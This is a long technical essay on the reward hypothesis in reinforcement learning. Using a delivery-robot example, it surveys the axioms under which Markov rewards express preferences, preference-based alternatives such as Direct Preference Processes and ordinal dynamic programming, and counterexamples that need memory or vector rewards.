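When γ(t) = 1, the axiom has a simpler meaning. Suppose a fair coin decides between an urgent delivery and a routine one, and the manager must attach a one-minute detour to one of them in advance. The axiom requires her to be indifferent about which delivery gets the detour, because either way it has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Someone who minds delay more when the parcel is urgent violates this version of the axiom.

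### The Markov reward theorem

The step from the axiom to a Markov reward takes a few lines of algebra. Give the empty history, in which nothing has happened, a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. Then apply the axiom to a history h and the empty history:

1/(1+γ(t)) u(t·h) + 0 = 1/(1+γ(t)) r(t) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) u(h).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

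This recursion gives the utility of a long history in terms of that of a shorter one. Over three steps it gives r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃, which is the ordinary discounted return if all the factors are equal. Conversely, if the recursion holds, then u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t), and setting them equal and rearranging gives the axiom.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may depend on the step, can express a preference relation if and only if the relation satisfies all five axioms. The preferences determine the discount wherever the futures after a step differ in value, so the engineer does not choose it separately.

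The theorem settles Sutton's hypothesis only under four assumptions about what his sentence means:

- A goal is a preference relation on lotteries over finite histories, and it does not refer to any particular environment.
- One policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, the lottery it produces is always at least as good.
- Maximising a cumulative sum means comparing expected discounted totals in the same long-run way, with discounts between 0 and 1.
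- Goals are "well thought of" as rewards if, for every such preference relation, some reward and discount rank policies in the same order.

The long-run comparison lets the theorem cover tasks that never end. Suppose that policy X earns 10 on its first step and 1 on every later step, while policy Y earns 2 on every step. X is ahead for eight steps, both have 18 after nine, and Y leads from then on, so Y ranks higher. Bowling and colleagues prove that when the discount is 1, a policy with a higher average reward always overtakes one with a lower average, so the theorem also applies to people who care about long-run averages.

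The rule leaves some policies unranked. If one policy's running total alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever and another's alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, neither stays ahead. The ranking of policies can therefore be incomplete even when the ranking of lotteries is complete. Bowling and colleagues present their rule as one simple way to handle endless sequences and mention alternatives.

They also describe a procedure for recovering the reward and the discount from someone's preferences. It sorts the empty history, every single step and every step taken twice, then finds their break-even points by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers. If a step has a utility of 2 on its own and 3 when taken twice, the recursion gives 3 = 2 + 2γ, so γ = 0.5. A step with a reward of 0 needs a different follow-up, because repeating it gives 0 for any γ. With 50 kinds of step, there are 101 short records. Seven questions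 for each give an accuracy of about one percentage point, so the manager would face roughly 700 questions, besides those needed for the sorting. That is a lot of questions, but far fewer than she would face if she judged every trajectory separately. The procedure also assumes that her preferences satisfy the five axioms.

### Variable discounts, memory and simple sums

The idea of deriving the discount from preferences predates this theorem. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asked whether rational preferences must have the fixed discount factor that most systems use. His counterexample is an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up. Staying forever on the low path has a utility of 100, on the high path 50, and on the middle path 0. Pitis also assigns utilities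 to four routes that change paths, and none of these judgements looks irrational. But if rewards with a discount factor of 0.9 have to match the best routes, the high path gets a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs for every fixed factor below 1.

The recursion explains why a fixed factor is so restrictive. Adding one step on a path to a route moves the route's utility towards the utility of staying on that path for ever. With γ = 0.9, the extra step always closes 10 per cent of the gap, whichever path it is on. Letting the factor differ between paths removes this restriction.

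Pitis derives such a variable discount from seven axioms. Four correspond to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The other three require indifference between policies that produce the same process, agreement between plans made just before an action and just after it, and a mild form of impatience. His discount can exceed 1 for some steps, as long as later rewards count for less in the long run.

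He also proves that for any preferences that satisfy his axioms, there is a reward with a fixed discount below 1 whose optimal values equal the true utilities of the optimal policy. The discrepancies affect only suboptimal policies. An engineer can therefore keep a fixed discount if only the best policy needs to rank first, but sometimes cannot if the full ordering matters.

Pitis defines preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, because he considers single trajectories hard to judge. If the robot goes down the ramp and the parcel happens to survive, it is unclear whether a person comparing that trajectory with another should count the risk or only the result. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh nevertheless use lotteries over trajectories, which they find simpler, and replace Pitis's additional conditions with one axiom, memorylessness. It requires that the comparison of two futures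 not depend on what came before them.

Bowling and colleagues mention a familiar pattern of preferences that violates it. Someone may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but after 100 days prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day, even though the two options are the same as before.

The four original axioms and memorylessness together give every step a reward and a positive multiplier for whatever follows. The multiplier works like a discount but can be greater than 1. To get a simple sum, in which every multiplier is 1, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity. It implies, among other things, that two improvements always combine into a larger one.

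Memorylessness does not guarantee that a better first step followed by a better future is better overall. Suppose one first step has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1, and another has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. The step with the reward of 2 is better on its own, and a future with a utility of 10 is better than one with a utility of 8. Yet the two better parts together have a utility of 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while the two worse parts together have a utility of 1 + 1 × 8 = 9.

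An even stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, suits goals for which only the final state matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess as an example and contrast it with figure skating, where judges evaluate the whole performance.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of a step t followed by a history h |
|---|---|
| None | Any number, chosen separately for each history |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
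| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | A value for the final state minus a value for the starting state |

Bowling and colleagues state that their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any non-negative number. Their proof covers only positive values, and the claim fails at 0. If γ(t) = 0, nothing after the step counts, so t·A and t·B tie even when A is better than B, which memorylessness forbids. This matters for the delivery robot because a breakage ends its run. In their 2025 paper, Shakerinava and colleagues restate memorylessness to fix the problem. Each event must either preserve all comparisons between futures or turn them all into ties, in which case its multiplier is 0.

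### The same class described by visit frequencies

Colaço Carr and colleagues characterise Markov rewards in a second way, which makes it easier to see what such a reward leaves out. They begin with a feature, which is the part of the history that an agent retains, such as its latest observation. A feature paired with an action is a kind of step. Every moment in the run has a weight, and the visit frequency of a kind of step is the expected share of the total weight that belongs to moments when that kind of step occurs.

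Suppose the robot drives for two steps and then hands over the parcel, and the weights of the three steps are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which total 1.75. The visit frequency is 1.5/1.75, or about 0.857, for driving and 0.25/1.75, or about 0.143, for handing over. If the reward is −0.1 for driving and 1 for handing over, the average reward at these frequencies is about 0.057. Multiplying this average by the total weight of 1.75 gives 0.1, which equals the discounted return, −0.1 − 0.05 + 0.25.

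They prove that a reward on kinds of step, added up with these weights, expresses a preference relation exactly when two conditions hold. The first is that the preference between any two lotteries depends only on their visit frequencies, and the second is that the ranking of frequencies satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The proof treats the frequencies as a probability distribution over kinds of step, which works because they add up to 1. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem then assigns a number to each kind of step, and these numbers are the rewards. More than one set of rewards may express the same preferences.

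The manager can apply this version without algebra by asking whether she cares about anything besides how often each kind of step happens, with the given weights for time. She does if she wants logged deliveries and the features do not show the log entry, as plans A and B illustrated.

The two characterisations treat time differently. Bowling and colleagues let the discount depend on what happens at each step, so it can drop to 0 the moment a parcel breaks. Colaço Carr and colleagues use weights that depend only on the time and are fixed in advance, so the features must record that the run is over. But these weights can increase over time, which suits a manager who cares only about where the robot is at closing time.

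### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Later papers have built on these theorems. Shakerinava and colleagues show that if the γ in temporal γ-indifference is the same at every step, the result is the standard discounted return. They also drop continuity, which leads to ordered lists of rewards instead of single numbers. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that, once the first four axioms hold, the fifth is equivalent to a property of the utility function that the paper calls indifference to γ. An engineer who already has a utility function can therefore check it for this property instead of checking the fifth axiom directly.

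*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the recursion to preferences that depend on the full history. Its axioms include completeness, transitivity, a stronger form of continuity covering entire life paths, and agreement between a person's present and future selves once the next state is known. The utility of a history still follows from what comes next, but the rules for combining values across time and chance can vary with the past. A step-by-step calculation therefore does not require a Markov reward.

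### How far the result supports the hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues identify the conditions under which the reward hypothesis is true, and say that their result does not simply affirm or refute it. The dispute is then about whether people's goals meet those conditions.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that anyone who writes a Markov reward for a goal forces that goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether this is appropriate. Their main example is completeness, which does not allow two experiences to be incomparable, as a walk on the beach and eating breakfast may be. They do not want to abandon rewards, but they recommend knowing what a reward excludes and staying open to other ways of describing goals, of which preferences are only one. David Abel also co-wrote *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, so this is not an independent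 assessment of that paper.

The five axioms are not equally well supported as conditions of rationality. Someone who violates transitivity may be open to exploitation, and the fire-drill argument gives independence some support. Nothing comparable supports the fifth axiom. It is reasonable for a manager to want logged deliveries, yet whether her preferences satisfy the axiom can depend on something as trivial as a sticker on the parcel.

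Pitis shows that a richer description of the state can always provide the missing information. He treats two histories as the same state only if they end in the same original state and the person ranks all future policies identically after both. Preferences then no longer depend on the past, but he warns that there may be infinitely many of these new states, even uncountably many, when the original number was finite. The hypothesis is therefore well supported for rewards that may use the whole history, but for Markov rewards it depends on whether somebody can find a manageable set of features.

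The axioms also face a challenge from psychology, since people often violate them. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. Many people would choose a certain £1 million over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. These two choices together violate independence. In each pair, both options share an 89 per cent chance of the same result, which is £1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. The remaining 11 per cent is identical across the pairs, so anyone who prefers the certain £1 million should also prefer the 11 per cent chance of £1 million.

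Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from acting on it. Their theorem assumes that goals can be expressed rationally, and a person can have a coherent goal and still choose badly. Pitis likewise regards violations of the axioms as an inevitable result of limited reasoning. He cites a review that found little empirical support for discounted utility as a description of human behaviour, but answers that his axioms concern how an agent ought to choose.

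This reply works well for people who see the conflict in Allais's choices and change one of them, because their goal fit the axioms all along. It is less convincing for someone who understands the argument and stands by both choices because they value certainty. Their considered goal violates independence, and no expected return over the money they receive can express it. A defender of the hypothesis must either call that person irrational or describe the outcomes more finely, for example by counting the regret of losing a sure £1 million as part of the result. Finer descriptions can make almost any choice fit the hypothesis, but it rules out less as the defender allows more of them.

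## The view that preferences can define a goal without a reward

Someone who stands by both of Allais's choices can also drop the reward and keep her ranking. To act, an agent needs a policy that ranks at least as high as every other. It does not need to know how much better that policy is, or which gamble would be exactly as good as a slow delivery. Colaço Carr and colleagues take this position with the Direct Preference Process, and their main theorem gives a condition under which a ranking is enough.

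### Optimal at every history

In a Direct Preference Process, an optimal policy must lead, from every attainable history, to a lottery at least as good as the one any other policy would lead to. A history is attainable if some policy has a positive chance of producing it in the given environment. The history in which the delivery robot has just turned onto the ramp is therefore attainable, even if the robot's actual policy always takes the corridor.

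This standard is demanding because it covers situations the policy never reaches. A policy that always takes the corridor is not optimal if it would drive the robot in circles on the ramp, even though it never takes the robot there. When a reward expresses the ranking, the definition agrees with the usual one in reinforcement learning, where an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every history onwards.

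### A numerical objective with no optimal policy

Not every total and transitive ranking has an optimal policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove this with a two-step problem, illustrated here with the robot. The robot starts in the mail room. At each step it either hoots or stays silent, and a coin flip then determines whether it is next in the mail room or the lobby. Let h be the history in which the robot stays silent at the first step and the coin flip keeps it in the mail room. If every trajectory in a lottery begins with h, the lottery's score is its expected number of hoots. Otherwise, the score is minus that number.

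At the start, no policy can guarantee h, because the coin may send the robot to the lobby. Every policy's lottery therefore gets the minus sign, and the best score is 0, which a robot gets by never hooting. Once h has happened, every trajectory that is still possible begins with it, so the sign changes and a hoot scores 1 while silence scores 0.

| What the robot does after h, if it is silent everywhere else | Score from the start | Score from h |
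|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| Hoots | −0.5 | 1 |

A policy has to be silent after h to be best from the start, but it has to hoot there to be best from h. No policy does both, so this ranking has no optimal policy, even though it is total and transitive.

This happens because the preferences are inconsistent. Adding a hoot after h is an improvement when h is certain, but makes things worse when h is only one side of a coin flip. Allais's choices have the same structure and seem less contrived. Suppose a game ends at once with nothing 89 times in 100, and otherwise lets the player pick either a certain £1 million or a 10-in-11 chance of £5 million. Before the game starts, she is choosing between an 11 per cent chance of £1 million and a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, and she prefers the second. But if the game continues, she can have £1 million for certain, and if she values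 certainty she will want to take it. She has no optimal policy either, so giving up the reward has not solved her problem.

She could reply that the definition is too strict. If she commits to a policy in advance, it only needs to be best from the start, and she has one that is. Paul Weng obtained a result of this weaker kind for problems in which rewards have an order but no size, and policies are compared by a quantile of their results, such as the median. An optimal policy exists for any given starting state, but which policy is optimal depends on that state. That may be enough for a robot that nobody will reprogram during a run. But a manager who checks on her silent robot just after h will want to change its policy, because another is better by her own ranking.

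### What consistency guarantees

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that consistency removes the conflict. If the ranking of lotteries over attainable trajectories is total, transitive and consistent, there is an optimal policy that does not choose its actions at random. The manager does not have to rank trajectories that cannot occur in her building.

The theorem also shows that a policy is optimal if, at every attainable history, following it is at least as good as taking any one action first and then following it. Testing a policy therefore requires comparing it only with these single departures, not with every other plan.

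The proof uses backward induction, starting at the last step of the run, where each action leads to a lottery over finished trajectories. There are finitely many actions and the ranking is total, so some action is at least as good as all the others, and the policy takes it. One step earlier, each action leads to a mixture of these lotteries, because the environment draws an observation and the run then continues with the choices already fixed. The policy again takes the best action, and the procedure moves back one step at a time until it reaches the start.

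This would fail if a good choice at a late history could spoil the lottery at an earlier one, as the hoot does. Suppose that an action leads to lottery A₁ with probability α and to A₂ otherwise, and that B₁ and B₂ are at least as good as A₁ and A₂. Then

αA₁ + (1 − α)A₂ ≼ αB₁ + (1 − α)A₂ ≼ αB₁ + (1 − α)B₂.

Each comparison improves one branch and leaves the other unchanged, so consistency applies to each, and transitivity links the two. Better continuations therefore never make the earlier lottery worse. Random choice cannot help, because a policy that flips a coin between two actions produces a mixture of their lotteries, and by the same reasoning this mixture cannot rank above the better of the two.

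The proof uses only one direction of independence, that a mixture with better branches is at least as good. It does not use continuity or the opposite direction of independence, that two mixtures with a common part can tie only if the parts that differ also tie. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, a reward can express a ranking only if the ranking satisfies both of these conditions, so some rankings have an optimal policy but no reward that expresses them.

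### Bellman's equation as a special case

Much of reinforcement learning relies on an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman published in 1957. The equation follows from the test for optimal policies once a reward expresses the ranking, because "at least as good" then means "has at least as high an expected return". Rewards from before the history h are the same on both sides of the comparison, so they cancel out.

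Write V(h) for the expected sum of rewards from h onwards under the policy, r(h) for the reward at h, and ρ(o | h, a) for the probability of observing o after action a. The history that results is h·a·o. The test then requires V(h) to be at least as large as

r(h) + Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) V(h·a·o)

for every action a. But V(h) is also the average of these amounts over the actions that the policy may take, and an average cannot exceed the largest amount in it. The two are therefore equal:

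V(h) = maxₐ [ r(h) + Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) V(h·a·o) ].

Without discounting, Bellman's equation gives the robot at the mail-room door 0.4 for the corridor and 0.25 for the ramp, so V is 0.4 and the robot should take the corridor. The instruction would be the same if a manager had said only that she preferred the corridor's lottery. Working backwards from the end of the run requires only such comparisons, not the numbers that Bellman's equation needs.

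### A goal with unacceptable risks

The earlier rule that any risk of hitting a visitor is worse than every safe lottery is a goal of this kind. Suppose a slow delivery is now worth 1 and a fast one 2, and a lottery with a collision risk q above zero scores βe^q, with β = −1. Colaço Carr and colleagues require only that β be lower than every safe value, but β must also be negative, or the score would not fall as the risk rises.

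There is a 50 per cent chance that the robot will meet a crowd in the lobby and be unable to avoid a collision. If the lobby is empty, the robot can drive slowly or fast. From the start, both plans have q = 0.5 and tie at about −1.65, so independence fails as before.

Continuity also fails. A guaranteed slow delivery scores 1, but no gamble between a fast delivery and a collision does, because a gamble with any chance of a collision scores below −1 and one with no chance scores 2. So no reward can express the ranking, even one that depends on the whole history.

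Backward induction still finds an optimal policy. If the robot finds the lobby empty, driving fast scores 2 and driving slowly scores 1, so it drives fast. The fast and slow plans are equally good from the start, but the slow plan is not optimal because it is worse once the robot has seen the empty lobby. This could not happen with an expected return, since a policy that is best from the start is also best at every history it has some chance of reaching. Goals that use a second criterion only to break ties also have optimal policies without a reward.

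The rule would be a poor one for a manager to use, because no robot in a real building has a collision risk of exactly zero. Every available lottery therefore scores −e^q, and deliveries no longer affect the ranking. A risk of one in a million scores about −1.000001, and a risk of one in two million scores slightly higher, whatever happens to the parcel. Under this rule, the robot should stay wherever it is least likely to meet anyone. The example proves that an optimal policy can exist without a reward, but it is weak evidence that useful goals have this form.

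### Agents with limited memory

An optimal policy may depend on the whole history, but most agents retain only a feature of it. For example, the manager who wants logged deliveries might use a robot that cannot remember its earlier stops. When the robot is outside reception, it should go in if nobody has logged the parcel and drive past if somebody has. If both histories leave the robot with the same feature, no single action is right for both.

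Colaço Carr and colleagues generalise this. They state that an optimal policy based on features exists if and only if, at each point in time, some action is best after all the attainable histories that share a feature. This condition is sufficient, but with consistency alone it is necessary only for policies that do not randomise. Suppose a manager judges each lottery by its best possible outcome, which is a consistent way to rank lotteries. One of two doors is locked, and the robot has forgotten which. If it flips a coin to choose, it may go straight through the open door, and the manager judges the coin flip by that outcome alone. The coin flip is therefore optimal whichever door is locked, although neither door is the best choice in both cases. Independence would exclude this exception, because mixing in a worse action would then always make the lottery worse.

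Colaço Carr and colleagues also offer conditions that are easier to check. First, the ranking must depend only on visit frequencies, as it does for a Markov reward, but the ranking of those frequencies need only be total, transitive and consistent. Second, if two histories have the same feature, each action must lead to the same probabilities for the next observation, and the same observation must lead to the same next feature. A robot that stores only its position fails this condition if a weak battery changes how it crosses the sill. They call the second condition a strong assumption and leave relaxing it to future work.

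### Ordinal dynamic programming

The central idea appeared in operations research in 1974, when Mitten's *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* proposed replacing the real-valued objective of dynamic programming with preference relations. Mitten gave conditions under which the backward procedure still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. He pictured a dialogue in which a computer collects and presents the alternatives at one stage and a person picks the best before they move to the next. He recommended the approach for designing facilities and for public projects over several periods, where a simple figure for cost or benefit is inadequate.

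Mitten's processes had a fixed end. Sobel (1975), in *Ordinal Dynamic Programming*, extended the approach to processes that never end, whether or not they involve chance. He showed that if any policy is optimal, then some stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every step, is optimal too. He also showed that policy improvement, a standard method that repeatedly revises a policy, still leads to better policies without numerical rewards.

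Colaço Carr and colleagues describe Mitten's model as the closest to their own. Mitten assumed that the decision-maker could compare partial plans at every state. They instead start from a single ranking of lotteries over whole trajectories, which is closer to the feedback people give to learning systems. They also let the environment depend on the full history.

*Multiattribute Shortest Path Problems* (Henig, 1994) reaches a conclusion that seems to conflict with theirs. Bellman's principle of optimality is that, from any point on an optimal path, the rest of the path is also optimal. Henig claims that, under common conditions, this principle holds for paths with several attributes if and only if a linear function of those attributes can represent the preferences.

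A route with two attributes, minutes and jolts, shows why linearity matters. The manager wants to keep the larger of the two totals as low as possible. From the lift, one way to the office takes 1 minute with 4 jolts, and another takes 3 minutes with 3 jolts. The second is better if only this part of the route counts, because its larger total is 3 rather than 4. But if the robot has already driven for 5 minutes without a jolt, the totals become 6 minutes and 4 jolts for the first way and 8 minutes and 3 jolts for the second. The first is now better, because its larger total is 6 rather than 8. With a linear score, the earlier 5 minutes would add the same amount to both ways and leave their order unchanged.

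The two results are compatible because Henig's principle concerns the best continuation from a place, whereas in a Direct Preference Process the best continuation can also depend on the history. A robot that reaches the lift after 5 minutes has a different history from one that starts there, so the policy can send them different ways. The drawback is that the policy may need a separate entry for every history.

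### The case for keeping a reward

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten possible observations and four actions, there can be about 41 billion histories of six steps. Backward induction has to find the best of four lotteries at each history, and without a formula for the ranking, a person has to choose. Mitten's dialogue suits a public project with a handful of stages, but nobody could conduct it for a robot. A Markov reward on the same observations and actions consists of 40 numbers, which a computer can use to make the comparisons.

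Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup's theorem establishes that a solution exists but does not address how an agent might learn it. It also assumes a fixed number of steps and finite sets of observations and actions. They justify the fixed length by noting that people can only rank finished trajectories, and they leave infinite sets to later work. The restriction to finite runs excludes cases like one in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025), which considers endless runs where the objective depends on the distribution of the total discounted reward. In its example, there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and ½. With a discount factor of ½, each action sets one binary digit of the agent's total reward. If the objective is to hit an irrational number exactly, the required digits never settle into a repeating pattern, so no stationary policy is optimal. If the objective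 were the standard expected discounted return, a stationary policy would be optimal.

Rewards also help extend people's judgements about short clips of behaviour to longer runs. When a person compares two clips of a robot, one ending at the office door and the other in the lift, she is partly guessing what will happen next, so her preference reflects her beliefs about the robot as well as her goal. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) sets out axioms under which such comparisons depend on the sum of rewards in each clip plus an estimate of what the final situation is worth. The reward function in that sum also determines her preferences between lotteries over endless trajectories. A ranking of clips without this structure would give no guidance about longer runs.

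Showing that rewards are practical does not show that they are accurate. It also leaves open the case of the head teacher who cannot rank a just response against a merciful one. The ordinal theorem does not cover this case either, because it requires a total ranking. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* deals with partial orders by distinguishing a greatest result, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other result beats. Bellman's principle holds for maximal results, but finding them takes significantly more effort.

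In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) also start from a partial order over trajectories, because people often leave pairs unranked. They define when one policy dominates another without using rewards. They then represent the order with several utilities at once and prove that finding the smallest sufficient number of utilities is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Finally, they give a fast algorithm that approximates a utility with Markov rewards, and they bound how much worse the resulting policy can be.

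This approach sensibly uses preferences to define the goal and the reward as a tool for pursuing it, with a known margin of error. But it departs from rewards less than it may appear to. *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, a companion poster by Drago, Mussi and Metelli, assumes that people's preferences come from an underlying utility that nobody has observed.

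### Circular preferences and endless runs

In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) return to two of the gaps: endless runs and the lack of a learning algorithm. They concede that earlier methods based on pairwise preferences were inefficient over long runs. Unlike reward-based methods, those methods also had no guarantee that a policy based on the current state could match one that uses the full history.

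A new model, the Markov decision contest, replaces the ranking of lotteries with a preference margin, a number for each pair of steps that expresses how strongly the user prefers one to the other. The margin changes sign when the two steps swap places. Two policies are compared by the average margin between steps drawn at random from the long run of each. A policy is optimal if no other policy has the advantage over it in this comparison.

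The definition works even when preferences are circular. One test uses a simulated two-legged walker, with a margin under which walking tall beats walking fast, fast beats steady, and steady beats tall. A walker that spends a third of its time on each ties with a walker that always does just one of them, because it wins a third of the comparisons, loses a third and draws a third. The mixed walker is optimal because nothing beats it.

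It is harder to say whether the user wanted an even split of time among the options. A person with circular preferences might find it no more satisfying than any other choice. The split makes more sense when the circular preferences belong to a group. A majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even if every member has a transitive ranking (Condorcet's paradox), and sharing the time is then a recognisable compromise.

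Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy in a contest needs no memory beyond the current state, though it may have to randomise. The result holds for environments in which how often each step occurs in the long run does not depend on where the agent starts. In such an environment with 100 states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, but solving a linear program with 501 variables gives an optimal policy exactly. The corresponding program for an ordinary reward has 400 variables, so the extra generality adds only 101.

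For larger problems they propose an algorithm called Hedged Policy Iteration, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that do well against the current policy. The guaranteed limit on its error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the limit takes four times as many rounds. They compared two versions with an earlier preference-based method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, on 13 simulated control tasks with runs of up to 2,048 steps. On the 11 standard tasks, one version learned significantly more efficiently than the earlier method in seven and less efficiently in one. For the other version, the counts were six and one. Both versions did better than the earlier method on the two tasks with circular preferences.

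These results are evidence of progress among preference-based methods but do not establish an advantage over rewards. In the 11 standard tasks, the preference margin was the difference between two rewards. The contest also loses part of what made the ordinal view attractive. A margin compares single steps, so it cannot express a preference for logged deliveries unless the state shows the log entry. It also reintroduces numbers, and needs more of them than a Markov reward does. For 50 kinds of step, a margin needs 1,225 numbers, one for each pair, instead of 50.

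## The view that some goals need memory or more than one number

If the state leaves out the log entry, neither a preference margin over single steps nor a Markov reward can favour logged deliveries. Critics of the reward hypothesis have found other goals that no Markov reward expresses. An engineer who meets one can add information to the state, let the reward depend on the whole history, or replace the single number with a list of numbers (a vector). Adding to the state is a simpler form of history-based reward, since a state that contained the whole history would make any reward Markov. A vector is a bigger change because it needs a rule for comparing one list with another, and that rule may rank lotteries in a way that no expected return can match.

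### Two good policies and two bad ones

Suppose the robot shuttles between the north and south entrances and leaves an English or French leaflet at each. The manager wants both languages on offer and doesn't mind which entrance has which. If the robot's choice depends only on where it is, it has four possible policies, and two are acceptable: English in the north and French in the south, or the reverse.

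The example has the structure of a counterexample by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). Two states alternate whatever the agent does, and the acceptable policies are those that act differently in each. Write n(E) for the discounted total that a Markov reward gives for always leaving English leaflets in the north, s(F) for French in the south, and so on. The acceptable policies have the values

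n(E) + s(F) and n(F) + s(E),

and the bad ones have the values

n(E) + s(E) and n(F) + s(F).

Under any Markov reward, the values of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as the values of the two bad ones. If each acceptable policy had a higher value than each bad one, the acceptable pair would have the larger sum, so no Markov reward can separate the two pairs.

The problem is specific to this combination of policies. If the manager also accepted English at both entrances, a reward of 1 for English and 0 for French would give the three acceptable policies totals of 2, 1 and 1 per round trip, and the fourth policy, French at both entrances, a total of 0. But no Markov reward could make the three acceptable policies equal and the fourth worse, because if those three totals were equal, the fourth would have to equal them too.

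Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. It calculates how often each kind of step occurs under every acceptable policy, and under every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. A linear program then searches for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and the others worse by the largest possible margin, ε. For the leaflets, ε is 0, so no suitable reward exists.

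*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* reports tests of whether a suitable reward exists for random sets of acceptable policies, with 200 sets for each setting. Most of the environments had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore common among random ones, but this may not hold for the goals people choose, which are not random.

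Bowling and colleagues reply that the leaflet type of preference violates the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. After an English leaflet in the north, French is the better choice in the south. After a French one, it is the worse choice. A discount can shrink the difference between two futures or erase it, but it cannot reverse it. The repair is easy: if the state records the language of the last leaflet, the robot can earn 1 for every change of language. One bit of memory is enough. (David Abel is an author of both papers, so the reply refines the counterexample more than it disputes it.)

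A vector of rewards can also express this goal, up to a point. Miura, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some vector of Markov rewards characterises it. The engineer could count English and French leaflets separately and require an average of at least one of each per round trip. The acceptable policies then score (1, 1), and the bad ones score (2, 0) or (0, 2). However, a robot that flips a coin once and then leaves only English or only French leaflets for ever also averages (1, 1) across the two outcomes, although visitors never find both languages. This failure does not show up in the averages, but remembering the last leaflet makes it detectable.

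### Preferences about places the robot never reaches

The second counterexample of Abel and colleagues looks similar but has a different cause. Suppose a robot can stay in the mail room and sort parcels, or leave for the lobby. The manager accepts only one policy: stay and sort, and give way to visitors if ever in the lobby. Another policy also stays and sorts, but would push past visitors. The robot never enters the lobby under either policy, so both produce the same lottery, and every reward function gives them the same expected return from the start.

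Neither more memory nor a vector would help, because any way of scoring lotteries gives the two policies the same score. Bowling and colleagues answer that such a preference is not a goal in their sense, since they assume that preferences between policies follow from the lotteries those policies produce. Abel and colleagues had themselves noted that one of Pitis's axioms excludes such preferences.

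The manager can still sensibly worry that somebody might carry the robot into the lobby one day. If that can happen, the description of the environment should include it, and then the two lotteries differ. She could also use the standard of Colaço Carr and colleagues, which requires an optimal policy to do well from every attainable history. Under that standard, a reward of 1 for sorting in the mail room and 1 for giving way in the lobby makes the polite policy the only optimal one.

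*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a related but harder case, "modal" tasks, which depend on what an agent could have done as well as on what it did. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. Two robots in different buildings might drive down identical ramps and record identical trajectories, although only one of them could climb back up. Any ranking of trajectories treats the two robots the same, so even a history-based reward fails unless the observations show whether the robot can return. Within a single known building, an engineer can work that out in advance and add it to the state.

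### A penalty for variance

Many people would give up some expected return for a more predictable result. One way to write this down is to subtract a penalty for variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

score = mean return − λ × variance,

where λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1 itself. With a fair coin for the first reward, the two policies that matter are these:

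| Second choice | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 − 0.25λ |
| The opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The scores are equal at λ = 2. Above that weight, the agent does best by choosing the opposite of what it just received, so it needs to remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and recommend including more information in the state.

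That repair gets the best policy right, since an engineer can record the first reward and give a reward of 1 for the opposite choice. It does not recover the full ranking, because a variance penalty also violates independence. With λ = 4, a certain return of 2 scores 2 and beats a certain return of 1. If each is mixed with an even chance of 0, the first mixture has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −3. The second has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.5. The preference reverses, so no expected return can express the ranking, no matter how much of the history the reward depends on.

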